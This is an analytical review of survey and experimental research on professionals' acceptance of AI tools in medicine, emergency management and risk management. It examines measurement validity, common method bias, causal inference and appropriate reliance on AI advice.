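| Measure | What one of its items is about | UTAUT predictor it replaced | Total effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | AI supports complex clinical decisions | None | 0.607 |
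| Shared accountability | The manufacturer should share surgical responsibility | None (a new predictor) | 0.287 |
| Patient-centred communication | Telling patients that their opinion matters | Social influence | 0.082 |
| AI governance | Protecting patients' privacy is fundamental | Facilitating conditions | 0.057 (not significant) |
| Diagnostic complexity | Data are often incomplete | Effort expectancy | 0.054 (not significant) |

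The survey provides little evidence about the workplace, because the replacements measure something else. Dal Mas and colleagues interpret the 0.082 as a sign that endorsement by peers and institutions matters somewhat, but the items are about talking to patients. The governance items describe what ought to happen when a hospital uses AI. A surgeon could agree with all of them while working in a hospital with no AI, training or technical staff, so the weak result for governance is no reason to think that practical support is unimportant.

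Shared accountability looks like the second most important influence, and the text describes its effect of 0.287 as direct. That figure is actually the total effect, most of which passes through the other beliefs:

0.287 − 0.168 (through performance expectancy) − 0.041 (through the other three) = 0.078

Surgeons who wanted others to share responsibility also tended to expect more of AI, and these higher expectations account for more than half of the total effect on acceptance. The remaining direct effect is small, about the same size as that of patient-centred communication.

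Dal Mas and colleagues argue that clear rules on accountability would encourage adoption. They may be right, but they asked surgeons whether manufacturers, data managers and maintenance staff *should* share responsibility, and they acknowledge that they did not measure how clear surgeons found the existing arrangements. Surgeons who already expect to depend on AI also have more reason to want its maker to share the blame, so that expectation could easily explain their preference for shared responsibility.

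The outcome measure is another reason for caution. The paper calls it intention, but its four items cover opinions about AI, such as whether it makes clinical decisions easier, rather than what the surgeon plans to do. The performance expectancy items are also about whether AI supports clinical decisions, so the 0.607 partly reflects surgeons giving similar answers to similar questions.

### Emergency managers and risk managers

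Social influence was the strongest predictor of acceptance when Jennings (2013), in *User Acceptance of Technology*, surveyed emergency managers about decision support software. Emergency managers prepare a city or county for disasters and coordinate the response. Social influence may matter so much to them because, unlike a doctor with a diagnostic tool, they can do little with their software unless other organisations cooperate.

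Jennings studied non-AI software, such as WebEOC, that helps officials follow events during a disaster, assign tasks and track resources. Jennings contacted 1,452 local officials in Texas and neighbouring states and analysed complete responses from 194, about 13 percent. The final model explained 40 percent of the variation in intention.

| Belief | Correlation with intention | Coefficient with other predictors constant |
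|---|---|---|
| Social influence | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Performance expectancy | 0.40 | 0.13 (p = 0.055) |

The correlations in the middle column are nearly equal. Social influence is the strongest predictor only after the model accounts for the overlap between predictors, and its lead is uncertain. Each coefficient in the last column has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap of 0.18 between social influence and performance expectancy has a standard error of roughly 0.10 and could be due to chance.

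There is still good reason to expect social influence to matter in this profession, because disasters cross county lines and a program for sharing information is more useful if neighbouring counties have it too. An official who hears that the state wants everyone to use WebEOC therefore learns something about how useful it will be. Jennings asked about the wishes of regional partners and the state emergency agency as well as those of important people in general. Officials who worked with other agencies in more ways, such as joint planning or mutual aid agreements, also had stronger intentions to use WebEOC (0.16).

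Jennings also asked whether officials used the software at least once a month. The odds of monthly use were about three times as high in departments that employed a specialist in computer mapping. The officials' own ratings of facilitating conditions did not help to predict monthly use once the model included their intention to use the software. Having a colleague who can run the software may matter more than a general impression that support exists. Departments with a specialist may also have had larger budgets, which the model did not include.

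Interest in AI among emergency managers is now considerable, but support is patchy. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) draws on workshops that the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital program held between December 2025 and March 2026 with dozens of emergency managers, public officials, researchers and nonprofit leaders. Participants identified 40 possible uses of AI. The most popular were in situational awareness, which means working out what is happening during a disaster from many incomplete sources.

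RAND, a research organisation that worked on the same project, counted 1,179 AI products from 717 companies, but many of them handle only a narrow part of the job. An agency may therefore need several, each with its own contract, training and technical requirements. This slows down large agencies and can put AI out of reach for small ones. Few products automate coordination between organisations, although Jennings' results suggest that a shared system would have the most appeal for this part of the work.

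Some participants described staff who used personal accounts with AI chatbots and entered only public information, because their organisations had given them no clear guidance. These staff used AI even though facilitating conditions were poor. The example of the hospital with 20 computers depends on the assumption that staff can't get a tool on their own, which was reasonable for specialised software but is not true of chatbots. An organisation's support may affect which chatbots staff choose and what they do with them more than whether they use AI at all.

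The workshops did not measure intention or compare the strength of different beliefs. An experiment by Zhong and Xu, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2026, gives better evidence about cause and effect. They assigned 322 Chinese emergency officials to versions of AI recommendations that varied in how well the AI's reasoning matched the officials' own and how much empathy it expressed. Matching reasoning strongly increased adoption, while empathy had a weaker, separate effect.

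Zhong and Xu argue that officials need a rationale they can defend if something goes wrong. This fits a profession that has to justify its decisions to the public, and it resembles the surgeons' concern with accountability. But a simpler explanation is that people readily accept advice they already agree with. Users will like an AI that reasons exactly as they do, but it won't necessarily catch their mistakes.

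Business risk managers may also judge an AI system by whether they can explain it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Risk Management* reports a survey of 71 professionals in finance, insurance, chemicals and pharmaceuticals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They generally found AI useful, but usefulness alone did not guarantee acceptance. The gap between the explainability they wanted and the transparency they saw in AI was related to acceptance in a model with several predictors. Considered separately, neither the transparency they saw nor the importance they attached to explanations was significantly related to acceptance.

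That result makes sense, because if two risk managers both rate a system's transparency at 3 out of 5, but one wants a 3 and the other a 5, only the second has a reason to be dissatisfied. But with 71 respondents across two sectors and three countries, the results of a model with several predictors can change considerably if a few people answer differently.

### Age, gender, culture and type of tool

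Pham and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that the links between beliefs and intention vary far more between samples than chance would produce. Differences in people, countries and tools are the obvious possible explanations, but researchers have seldom tested them properly.

Older professionals might be less willing to use AI, or they might be equally willing but give more weight to ease of use, as UTAUT predicts. Testing the second possibility requires comparing how strongly ease of use predicts willingness to use AI in different age groups. Of the 46 studies Scipion and colleagues reviewed, 12 looked at the direct effect of characteristics such as age, but only one tested whether such characteristics changed the effect of another factor.

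Even the direct effects of age are inconsistent. Acceptance rose with age among the German-speaking risk managers. Among the US emergency managers, age had no clear link with intention, although younger officials were somewhat more likely to use the software every month.

The Chinese survey seems to show an effect of age on physicians, but it largely disappears on closer inspection. Physicians aged 45 or over scored 0.79 points lower on intention than those under 30, with experience held constant. Those with at least 21 years of experience scored 0.71 points higher than those with ten years or less, with age held constant. (Dai and colleagues' discussion reverses the second result.) Most physicians with that much experience are over 45, so both differences apply to them:

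−0.79 + 0.71 = −0.08

A typical senior physician is hardly less willing to use AI than a beginner, measured on a scale from 4 to 20. Among nurses, neither age nor years of experience made a significant difference.

Experience with AI is more clearly linked to intention. Chinese physicians who had used medical AI scored 0.49 points higher on intention than those who had not, and among nurses the difference was 0.59 points. Both differences shrank and were no longer significant once the model included respondents' beliefs. Using AI may have improved these people's opinion of it, or those who already thought well of it may have been the first to try it. In *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Austrian physicians who had never used AI also widely acknowledged its expected benefits.

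Men and women differed little. Jennings found a slightly stronger intention among women (p = 0.09), and Dai and colleagues found no significant difference among either physicians or nurses.

The pooled tests provide little evidence on whether the results differ by age or gender. Dingel and colleagues' comparison by age, for example, used only four samples. With so few, a simple correlation between average age and the strength of the link would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so such a test would detect only an almost perfect pattern.

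Comparisons between countries are difficult because culture is only one of many things that differ. According to the Page Center's *Building trust in AI during crises*, disaster communication professionals in the United Kingdom were more inclined to experiment with AI than those in the United States, who felt more exposed to negative consequences. That could reflect national attitudes to technology, but also differences in laws, employers or the tools available. The studies are also unevenly spread across countries. Most of those in Dingel and colleagues' meta-analysis took place in Asia, and only three of the 46 in Scipion and colleagues' review took place entirely in low-income or middle-income countries.

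The type of tool is the best-supported explanation for differences in results, though the evidence is thin. In Dingel and colleagues' meta-analysis, ease of use seemed to matter more for purely diagnostic systems than for those that also recommended treatment. But four of the 17 studies didn't specify the type of system, which leaves roughly a dozen samples to divide between the two types. The samples also came from different countries and professions, which could explain the difference instead. *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care* (2025), a systematic review, recommends that researchers state clearly which type of AI they are studying. Without that information, what looks like a difference between professions may be due to the tools their members had in mind.

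## Whether the surveys measure separate beliefs and show causes

Acceptance studies often end with advice that goes beyond their data. The usual reasoning is that people with more trust or higher performance expectancy have a stronger intention to use AI, so a hospital that raises either belief will also raise intention. Alsalloum and colleagues, for example, call trust a "central lever" for AI acceptance after surveying 182 people once.

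A hospital can use these survey results to increase acceptance only if trust and performance expectancy are separate beliefs, since otherwise it can't raise one without the other. The link between these beliefs and intention to use AI must also exist outside the questionnaire, and the beliefs must cause the intention. The respondents must also have been thinking of a system like the one the hospital wants them to use.

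### Questions that overlap

Dingel and colleagues quote a trust item from a survey of future physicians, "I believe AI could provide completely accurate diagnosis assistant service", and a perceived risk item from the survey of radiation oncologists, "the system might fail to deliver accurate contouring areas". Both items are about accuracy. Anyone who fully agrees with the first has little reason to agree with the second, and would presumably also expect the system to improve their work.

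A third quoted item, "I trust that recommendations from the AI-powered care pathway are reliable", contains the word "trust" but is also mostly about performance. None of the three items measures whether a doctor would be willing to depend on the system without checking it. This could explain why about half of trust's share of the explained variation in intention seemed to overlap with the UTAUT predictors.

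Trust and perceived risk seem to be separate beliefs in these surveys. Their correlations with intention are 0.73 and −0.21, and if the risk items simply measured trust in reverse, the second figure would be close to −0.73. The two quoted items also come from different studies, so no group of respondents answered both. This argument doesn't show that trust and performance expectancy are separate, because their correlations with intention are similar (0.73 and 0.66).

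### Acceptance results without respondents

The wording of an acceptance survey can produce some of its results even if nobody answers the questions. *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research* (Gefen and Larsen, 2017) demonstrated this with two collections of American press articles from 1998 to 2007, containing 84,836 business articles and 162,929 general news articles. The articles were unrelated to technology acceptance research, and an earlier project had selected them because they mentioned chief executives of large companies.

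Gefen and Larsen used latent semantic analysis, a method that treats words as related if they appear in similar documents. Software records which words occur in which articles and reduces this information to 500 numbers for each word. Adding these numbers across the words in a questionnaire item gives 500 numbers for the item. Researchers can then correlate two items as if 500 people had answered them.

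They applied this to Davis's items for usefulness and ease of use, and to three items for intended use. After they dropped four items that fitted more than one group, the rest fell into the three expected groups. Usefulness predicted intended use much better than ease of use did, with coefficients of 0.81 and 0.12 in the business articles and 0.73 and 0.15 in the news articles. In both collections, the two beliefs "explained" 53 percent of the variation in intended use, which is very close to what surveys of real people find.

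The result was very different with items from a 2003 survey about buying books and CDs online, for which real answers were available.

| Link | Real answers | Business articles | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use to usefulness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Usefulness to intention | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Ease of use to intention | 0.31 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Variation in intention explained | 67% | 2% | 0% |

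Word patterns reproduced the link between ease of use and usefulness almost perfectly, but they barely explained intention. Wording can therefore produce the link between usefulness and intention in one questionnaire but not in another, so researchers need to check each one separately.

Gefen and Larsen also tested whether real answers give a better model of how the items group together. They fixed the loadings, which show how strongly each item reflects its construct, at the values from the articles, and then measured how much worse the model fitted the real answers. The misfit rose from 62.82 to 71.11 with the business loadings and to 138.32 with the news loadings. They report a significant increase in both cases, but the increase they give for the business articles, 67.21, is actually the difference between the two article-based models. The correct figure is

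71.11 − 62.82 = 8.29

With seven loadings fixed, an increase of this size has a p-value of about 0.31, so the loadings from the business articles fitted the real answers about as well as loadings estimated from those answers. The case for the influence of wording is therefore somewhat stronger than Gefen and Larsen thought, but only for how the items are grouped.

Researchers have found similar effects in other fields. According to *semanticfa* (2026), which describes software for analysing questionnaire wording, Arnulf and colleagues found in 2014 that similarity of wording explained 47 to 79 percent of the variation in the correlations between items in surveys about organisations. Wording therefore helped to predict which pairs of items would correlate strongly, but this does not show that wording predicted how any particular person would answer.

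Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales From Text*, trained a language model to make such predictions for new questionnaires and compared them with people's answers. Its accuracy, where 1 is perfect, was 0.59 for correlations between new items and 0.84 for correlations between whole scales. The average error for a pair of items was 0.17, so if the model predicts a correlation of 0.40, the actual correlation could easily be 0.23 or 0.57.

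In *Revealing the influence of semantic similarity on survey responses*, Lehtonen, Buder-Gröndahl and Nordhoff (2025) studied a questionnaire on acceptance of automated driving, whose constructs included trust, performance expectancy and intention. They generated artificial answers using only the similarity in meaning between possible responses. These accounted for 40 percent of the correlations in real answers.

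But predicting a correlation from text doesn't show that the correlation is false. Newspapers may use "useful" and "use" in similar articles because people use what they find useful. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) makes the more general point that similar items may share real content as well as wording. Items for the same construct are also supposed to be similar. Davis had people sort the usefulness and ease items into groups before using them, so software should be able to recover those groups.

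Some evidence also suggests that people's answers reflect more than the wording of the questions. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) hid part of each person's answers to two questionnaires and tried to predict them, either from similarity of wording alone or with general-purpose language models. On the automated driving questionnaire, all three language models came closer to the real answers than the wording method did. Answers filled in by wording alone never reproduced the expected constructs, but the language models' answers did when at least half of a person's real answers were known.

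The language models may have been trained on the driving data, which are public, and this weakens the comparison. Their advantage was smaller on a second questionnaire, about light electric vehicles, whose data were not public. It disappeared when the models were given only a fifth of each person's answers.

The newspaper test needs only the questionnaire items, so it would be easy to repeat on the questionnaires that clinicians answer. Until somebody does, it is hard to know how much of the 0.73 correlation between trust and intention comes from how the items are worded.

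### Tests of discriminant validity

Researchers usually defend their constructs by testing for discriminant validity, which means that measures intended to capture different things actually do. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) proposes that two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs.

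Without correction for measurement error, two beliefs can look more distinct than they are. *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales* (Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters, 2025) gives an example in which two scales correlate at 0.62 but the constructs they measure correlate at 0.80.

The most popular test, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, uses the average share of variation in a scale's items that the construct explains. Two constructs pass if this share is larger, for both of them, than the square of the correlation between them. In the example by Pieters and colleagues, the shares are 0.59 and 0.49 and the squared correlation is 0.80², or 0.64, so the constructs fail, even though more than a third of the variation in each is not shared with the other.

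The test partly measures how noisy the individual items are, so two constructs with the same true correlation could pass with precise items and fail with noisy ones. Pieters and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the test. They recommend a procedure based on the corrected correlation and the reliability of whole scales, which measures how distinct the constructs are instead of giving a pass or a fail.

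Henseler and colleagues found in *A new criterion for assessing discriminant validity in variance-based structural equation modeling* (2015) that the criterion also errs in the other direction, often missing a real lack of discriminant validity. Their simulations used partial least squares, a type of structural equation modelling that estimates constructs differently, so both criticisms could be right.

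Choudhury applied a newer test, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio, to the blood calculator survey. The ratio compares correlations between items for different constructs with correlations between items for the same construct. It was 0.48, well below the usual limit of 0.85, which is good evidence that the clinicians did not treat expectancy and perceived risk as one belief.

All these tests have a more basic limitation when every answer comes from the same questionnaire. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske, who introduced discriminant validity in 1959, required at least two methods of measurement. A researcher might measure doctors' trust with a questionnaire and also by recording how often they act on advice without checking it. The two measures of trust should correlate more strongly with each other than the questionnaire's trust score does with its usefulness score. If they don't, the scores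 may reflect the shared questionnaire more than the separate beliefs it is meant to measure.

Few researchers use more than one method of measurement to check that their surveys measure separate beliefs. Rönkkö and Cho reviewed articles published from 2013 to 2016 in three leading journals of organisational research. Of the 105 that assessed discriminant validity, at most three used a technique that requires several methods. Research on technology acceptance also relied on a single method, at least in its first two decades. *A fast form approach to measuring technology acceptance and other constructs* (2008) notes that nearly all studies of the technology acceptance model had used the same type of rating scale.

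### One questionnaire at one sitting

Common method bias arises when the way researchers collect answers affects several measures at once. A nurse who has just had a bad shift may rate everything lower. Another may notice that they praised the system on the first page and feel obliged to say on the second that they intend to use it. Either effect would strengthen the correlation between beliefs and intention.

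Researchers often check for this with Harman's test, which puts all the items into one factor analysis and measures how much of the variation a single factor explains. By convention, more than 50 percent indicates a problem. Choudhury reports 51.28 percent for the blood calculator survey. The paper attributes this figure to "all factors together", but the test measures what one factor explains, so the wording is probably a mistake.

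The result says surprisingly little either way. If a questionnaire has 12 items and every pair correlates equally, the share that the first factor explains is

(1 + 11 × correlation) / 12

If mood is the only reason the items correlate, and every correlation is 0.40, the first factor explains 45 percent of the variance and the questionnaire passes, although all its findings are spurious. If there is no bias, but the beliefs are closely related and every correlation is 0.50, the first factor explains 54 percent and the questionnaire fails. A figure of 51 percent could come from bias, closely related beliefs or both.

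The direction of the bias is uncertain too. Some people tend to agree with statements whatever they say. This habit strengthens correlations between favourable statements, but weakens negative correlations between favourable and unfavourable ones. Suppose that intention truly correlates at 0.50 with trust and at −0.50 with perceived risk, and that a habit of agreeing adds a quarter as much variation to each score as the real beliefs do. The observed correlations would be

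trust and intention: (0.50 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.60

risk and intention: (−0.50 + 0.25) / 1.25 = −0.20

These invented numbers resemble the pooled results for clinicians, in which trust looks important and risk does not. Respondents' habit of agreeing with survey items might therefore be another reason for the weak link between perceived risk and intention, besides the mixing of different losses. Researchers could test this by rewording half the risk items so that agreeing with them indicates lower perceived risk.

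The best remedy is to take the outcome from another source, such as a log of what people did, as the 2003 UTAUT study did for use. Measuring beliefs and intention weeks apart also helps, since a bad mood seldom lasts that long, but it doesn't remove a lasting habit of agreeing. A cheaper method is to add a marker, a scale that has no sensible connection with AI. If the marker still correlates at 0.20 with the other scales, the questionnaire itself is the likely reason, and a correlation of 0.60 between trust and intention shrinks to

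(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50

This assumes that the bias affects every scale equally, which is rarely quite true.

Defenders of the surveys can point out that bias of this size would not overturn most results. Gefen and Larsen cite Malhotra, Kim and Patil's 2006 reanalysis of the online shopping data, which found that common method bias did not change which links the data supported. The clinical results also don't depend on one set of intention items. Dingel and colleagues found that performance expectancy correlated with intention at 0.68 in studies that used the UTAUT intention scale and 0.66 in studies that used other scales.

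So the questionnaire alone is unlikely to explain the link between these beliefs and intention. But it is much riskier to conclude that one belief matters more than another because their coefficients are, say, 0.30 and 0.20, since a modest bias could reverse their order.

### From belief to intention

A doctor may also decide to use a system first and think well of it afterwards. Someone who has told colleagues that they will try a new tool has a motive to believe that it works. Using the tool can also change their beliefs. Alsalloum and colleagues cite a survey of 3,666 radiology residents in China in which those with experience of AI were more likely to recognise its usefulness. As in the Chinese survey of physicians and nurses, either the experience or the favourable opinion may have come first.

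As with trust and perceived risk, reversing an arrow in a model often leaves its fit unchanged, so a good fit doesn't show which way the effect runs. Theory gives some support to the usual order, since it is natural to judge a tool before deciding whether to use it. That is a reason to expect an effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

The belief and the intention may also be correlated because something else raises both. If enthusiasm for technology correlates at 0.70 with both trust and intention, it will produce a correlation of 0.49 between them even if trust has no influence on intention. In that case, a hospital that raised trust without raising enthusiasm would see no change in intention.

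The meta-analysis by Dingel and colleagues partly tests this explanation, because one of its models includes innovativeness, which is close to such enthusiasm. In that model, innovativeness had a coefficient of only 0.04, while trust had a coefficient of 0.39, about the same as in the models without innovativeness. Enthusiasm for new technology is therefore unlikely to account for most of the link. Choudhury tried adding age, race, clinical experience and experience with the blood calculator to the model, and none had a significant effect. Other shared causes remain possible, such as a well-run department that chooses good tools and gives its staff time to use them.

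The coefficients for effort expectancy show how misleading it can be to read such models as causal. On its own, effort expectancy correlates at 0.55 with intention, but its coefficient in the five models that Dingel and colleagues fitted was much smaller and sometimes negative.

| Predictors in the model | Includes trust | Includes facilitating conditions | Coefficient for effort expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
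| The four UTAUT predictors | No | Yes | 0.08 |
| UTAUT, attitude, perceived risk | No | Yes | 0.05 |
| UTAUT without facilitating conditions, trust, innovativeness | Yes | No | 0.05 |
| UTAUT, trust, perceived risk | Yes | Yes | −0.06 |
| UTAUT, trust, anxiety | Yes | Yes | −0.11 |

Taken literally, the last two rows imply that making a system harder to use would make clinicians more eager to use it. All five coefficients are statistically significant, so a small p-value does not protect against this mistake. The coefficient turns negative only in the two models that contain both trust and facilitating conditions, not when trust is added alone.

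The likely reason is overlap between the predictors. With just ease and trust in a model, the coefficient for ease would be

(0.55 − 0.73 × overlap) / (1 − overlap²)

where "overlap" is the correlation between ease and trust. If the overlap is 0.70, the coefficient is 0.08. If it is 0.80, the coefficient is −0.09. A small change in how strongly two beliefs correlate is enough to change the sign, and the wording of the items could easily cause a change of that size. The pooled correlations also come from partly different samples, which adds to the uncertainty. If ease of use increases trust, as seems plausible, holding trust constant also hides the part of its effect that passes through trust.

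Measuring the same people twice would help to show whether trust or intention to use a system comes first. If trust causes intention, doctors who trust a system more in January should show a larger rise in intention by June than others who had the same intention in January. If intention causes trust, those with stronger intentions in January should show a larger rise in trust. Both could be true. Dingel and colleagues call for longitudinal studies of this kind, as well as experiments. They suggest that trust might matter most when a hospital introduces a system and less once people know it.

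Experiments can show more than surveys about what a belief does, but only if they change that belief. Post, Ünal and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining acceptance and acceptability of connected automated vehicles*, varied the complexity of traffic in a driving simulation. This affected neither acceptance nor people's views of the vehicles' safety and trustworthiness. Since these beliefs didn't change, the comparison can't show whether changing them would have affected acceptance. The same applies to the experiment in which a longer description of the fictitious program MedAssist made no difference to doctors' ratings.

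The sepsis experiment increased trust by showing the data behind each risk score. This supports only part of the usual inference, which also requires the extra trust to increase intention to use AI. Among patients, regulatory approval raised the odds of using an AI device without significantly increasing trust in its results. Trust may therefore not be the only way to increase willingness to use AI, though the study could have missed a small rise in trust.

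Even an experiment that increases acceptance may not show which belief caused the increase. Showing doctors that a system is accurate is likely to raise trust and performance expectancy and lower perceived risk together. This is a serious problem for a theory that treats these beliefs as having separate effects, but less so for a hospital, which mainly needs to know whether publishing accuracy figures leads more doctors to use the system.

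### Systems that respondents have not used

Many respondents, like most of the practitioners in the United Arab Emirates, have no experience with the AI they are judging. Alsalloum and colleagues cite another survey of health professionals in which only 17 percent had used AI in clinical practice. When respondents without experience say that AI is useful, they are describing an expectation, perhaps formed from the news.

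Dingel and colleagues distinguish initial trust, which people have before they encounter a system, from trust based on knowledge of it. The two may depend on different things. A good reputation can raise initial trust, but it is unlikely to reassure a doctor who has seen the program miss several tumours.

If a survey doesn't name a system, its respondents may also be thinking of different ones. One physician might imagine a program that reads scans, and another a chatbot that writes letters. If physicians who imagine a useful tool want it and those who imagine a useless one don't, performance expectancy and intention will correlate strongly. That correlation would reflect differences between the tools and would do little to explain why physicians differ in their willingness to use the same one.

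Researchers can reply that a hospital has to decide whether to buy a system before its staff have used it, so it needs to know their initial expectations. This is a good reason to study those expectations, provided the survey describes the system the hospital might buy.

The meta-analysis by Dingel and colleagues covers nothing after 2023, and AI has since become much more common in medical practice. Average opinions have probably changed, but the links between beliefs and intention may be more stable. Dingel and colleagues found that these links did not change significantly with year of publication. For trust, however, the estimate is compatible with its correlation with intention falling by as much as 0.10 a year or rising by as much as 0.03. If it fell by 0.10 a year, the correlation of 0.73 would soon be out of date.

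### Who answers and what gets published

Most of these surveys rely on volunteers, who are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. This makes average ratings unreliable, so a finding that 80 percent of respondents are willing to use AI may not hold for the whole profession. Correlations between beliefs are less affected, because enthusiasts can still differ from one another. But hospitals most need to persuade people with a low opinion of AI, and if none of them take part, the survey can't show what would change their minds.

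Publication bias could also make pooled estimates too high, because studies that find no link may stay unpublished if journals prefer significant results. Dingel and colleagues asked for unpublished data through a mailing list of German psychologists and by writing to the researchers whose studies they had included, but obtained none. They also considered only studies in English.

Publication bias probably matters little for performance expectancy. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is near 0.66, almost every study of that size will reach significance, and few will go unpublished for lack of it. The estimate for perceived risk is more vulnerable because the pooled correlation is only −0.21. If the true correlation were −0.10, most studies of that size would not reach significance, and those that did would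 overstate the link.

### Criticism of the models themselves

Some critics object to the models more than to the measurements. Dingel and colleagues, who found support for UTAUT among clinicians, list several such criticisms. UTAUT covers an individual's intention and largely leaves out how well a technology fits its task. It also can't show whether a belief is well founded. A clinician who wrongly expects a poor system to improve diagnoses, and therefore intends to use it, still fits the model, because high performance expectancy goes with high intention.

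Critics also say that UTAUT focuses on individuals when many projects fail for other reasons. An alternative framework covers nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. It includes organisational processes and national policy as well as individual users, so it could explain cases where hospital staff are willing to use the software but never receive it.

The usual defence is that a simple model can be useful without covering everything. The four UTAUT predictors explain about half of the variation in clinicians' intentions with a short questionnaire, and thousands of papers have replicated the older technology acceptance model in other settings. But Gefen and Larsen suggest that shared word meanings may partly explain this record. If so, another replication with the same items adds less support than it seems to. A replication with different items, a different source for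 the outcome or a randomly assigned change would add more.

### Checks for reading an acceptance study

- **Items:** Read the questions themselves. If a trust item would fit equally well on the usefulness scale, don't rely on the difference between the two coefficients.
- **Overlap:** Look for the correlations between beliefs after correction for measurement error. Distrust any ranking of beliefs that correlate at 0.80 or more.
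- **Outcome:** Find out whether the outcome is an opinion, a plan or a record of behaviour, and whether it comes from the same questionnaire as the beliefs.
- **Signs:** Compare each coefficient with the simple correlation. If the sign has changed, overlap between predictors is a likelier reason than a real reversal.
- **Change:** Check whether the researchers changed anything at random or measured the same people more than once. If they did neither, treat "effect" as another word for association.
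- **System:** Note which system the respondents were judging, whether they had used it, and in what year they answered.
- **Sample:** Compare the people who answered with the people whose behaviour the study is supposed to explain.

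## Whether more acceptance makes high-stakes decisions better

The advice to build trust in AI and make it seem less risky also appears outside acceptance studies. The Markle Foundation concluded from Aspen Digital's workshops with emergency managers that many agencies lack the capacity and trust to use AI tools responsibly. It plans to address this with training, pilots and a playbook. The emergency managers also worried about relying on AI too much.

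Building trust improves decisions only if people who accept AI more also rely on it more, and if people who rely on it more make better decisions. The first premise is doubtful. Surveys seldom link intentions to recorded behaviour, and in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict their treatment decisions. Even if the first premise held everywhere, the second could fail, because some of the extra advice people follow will be wrong.

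### Two practitioners with the same acceptance rate

Suppose an AI advises on 1,000 cases and is right in 900. A practitioner working alone is right in 80 percent of cases, whether the AI is right or wrong about them. The practitioner would make 800 right decisions by ignoring the AI and 900 by copying it every time.

Two practitioners each follow the advice in 895 of 1,000 cases and decide the rest on their own, so both have an acceptance rate of 89.5 percent. One can't tell correct advice from wrong advice and follows 89.5 percent of each. The other follows 95 percent of the correct advice and 40 percent of the wrong advice.

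| | Cannot tell good advice from bad | Can partly tell |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 805.5 | 855 |
| Wrong advice followed | 89.5 | 40 |
| Right decisions among the 105 made alone | 84 | 84 |
| Right decisions in total | 889.5 | 939 |

The second practitioner makes about 50 more correct decisions than the first, although the two would look the same in a record of overrides. The first would do slightly better by always following the AI.

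*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The same practitioner can do both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance is harder to measure than reliance, because it also depends on whether the advice was good.

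*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) divides decisions into four groups by whether the advice was correct and whether the person followed it. People in that experiment chose between two answers, so anyone who overrode wrong advice was automatically right. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one, which is why the practitioners in the example are right in only 80 percent of the cases they decide alone.

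A campaign to build trust could make the second practitioner's decisions worse. Following one more piece of correct advice adds only 0.2 right decisions on average, because the practitioner would probably have been right anyway, while following one more piece of wrong advice loses 0.8. Decisions therefore improve only if the campaign leads the practitioner to follow more than four extra pieces of correct advice for every extra piece of wrong advice. If the practitioner ends up following 99 percent of the correct advice and 60 percent of the wrong advice, the acceptance rate rises from 89.5 to 95.1 percent, but the number of right decisions falls from 939 to 930.

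The same campaign might help the first practitioner a little. The AI is right 90 percent of the time and the practitioner 80 percent, so for every 100 extra pieces of advice the practitioner follows at random, ten more decisions are right. If the AI were right in only 70 percent of a hospital's cases, the same change would make ten more decisions wrong.

Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, so the example probably overstates how often the practitioners would be right when the AI is wrong. If a practitioner working alone were right in only half of the 100 cases that the AI gets wrong, but still in 80 percent overall, the second practitioner would make about 923 right decisions, still 33 more than the first.

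### When the advice is wrong

Professionals trained to question AI can still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

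Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95 percent interval 8 to 20). The second group received flawed recommendations in only half of their cases, so the loss on those cases was about 28 points if the other cases were unaffected. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

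The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. But a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong advice reduced accuracy well below the baseline. A tool that was wrong half the time would be unusually bad, so the 14 points are not an estimate of the harm from AI in ordinary practice.

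To measure over-reliance properly, researchers need to know how often people would have made the AI's mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested possible diagnoses, which the doctors could see in some consultations but not in others.

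The doctors named the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.3 percent of consultations without the assistant and 74.6 percent with it. When the assistant's top suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis as their first choice in 55.8 percent of cases, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who had not seen it. Most of the agreement with wrong advice might have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), though the data are also compatible with a large effect.

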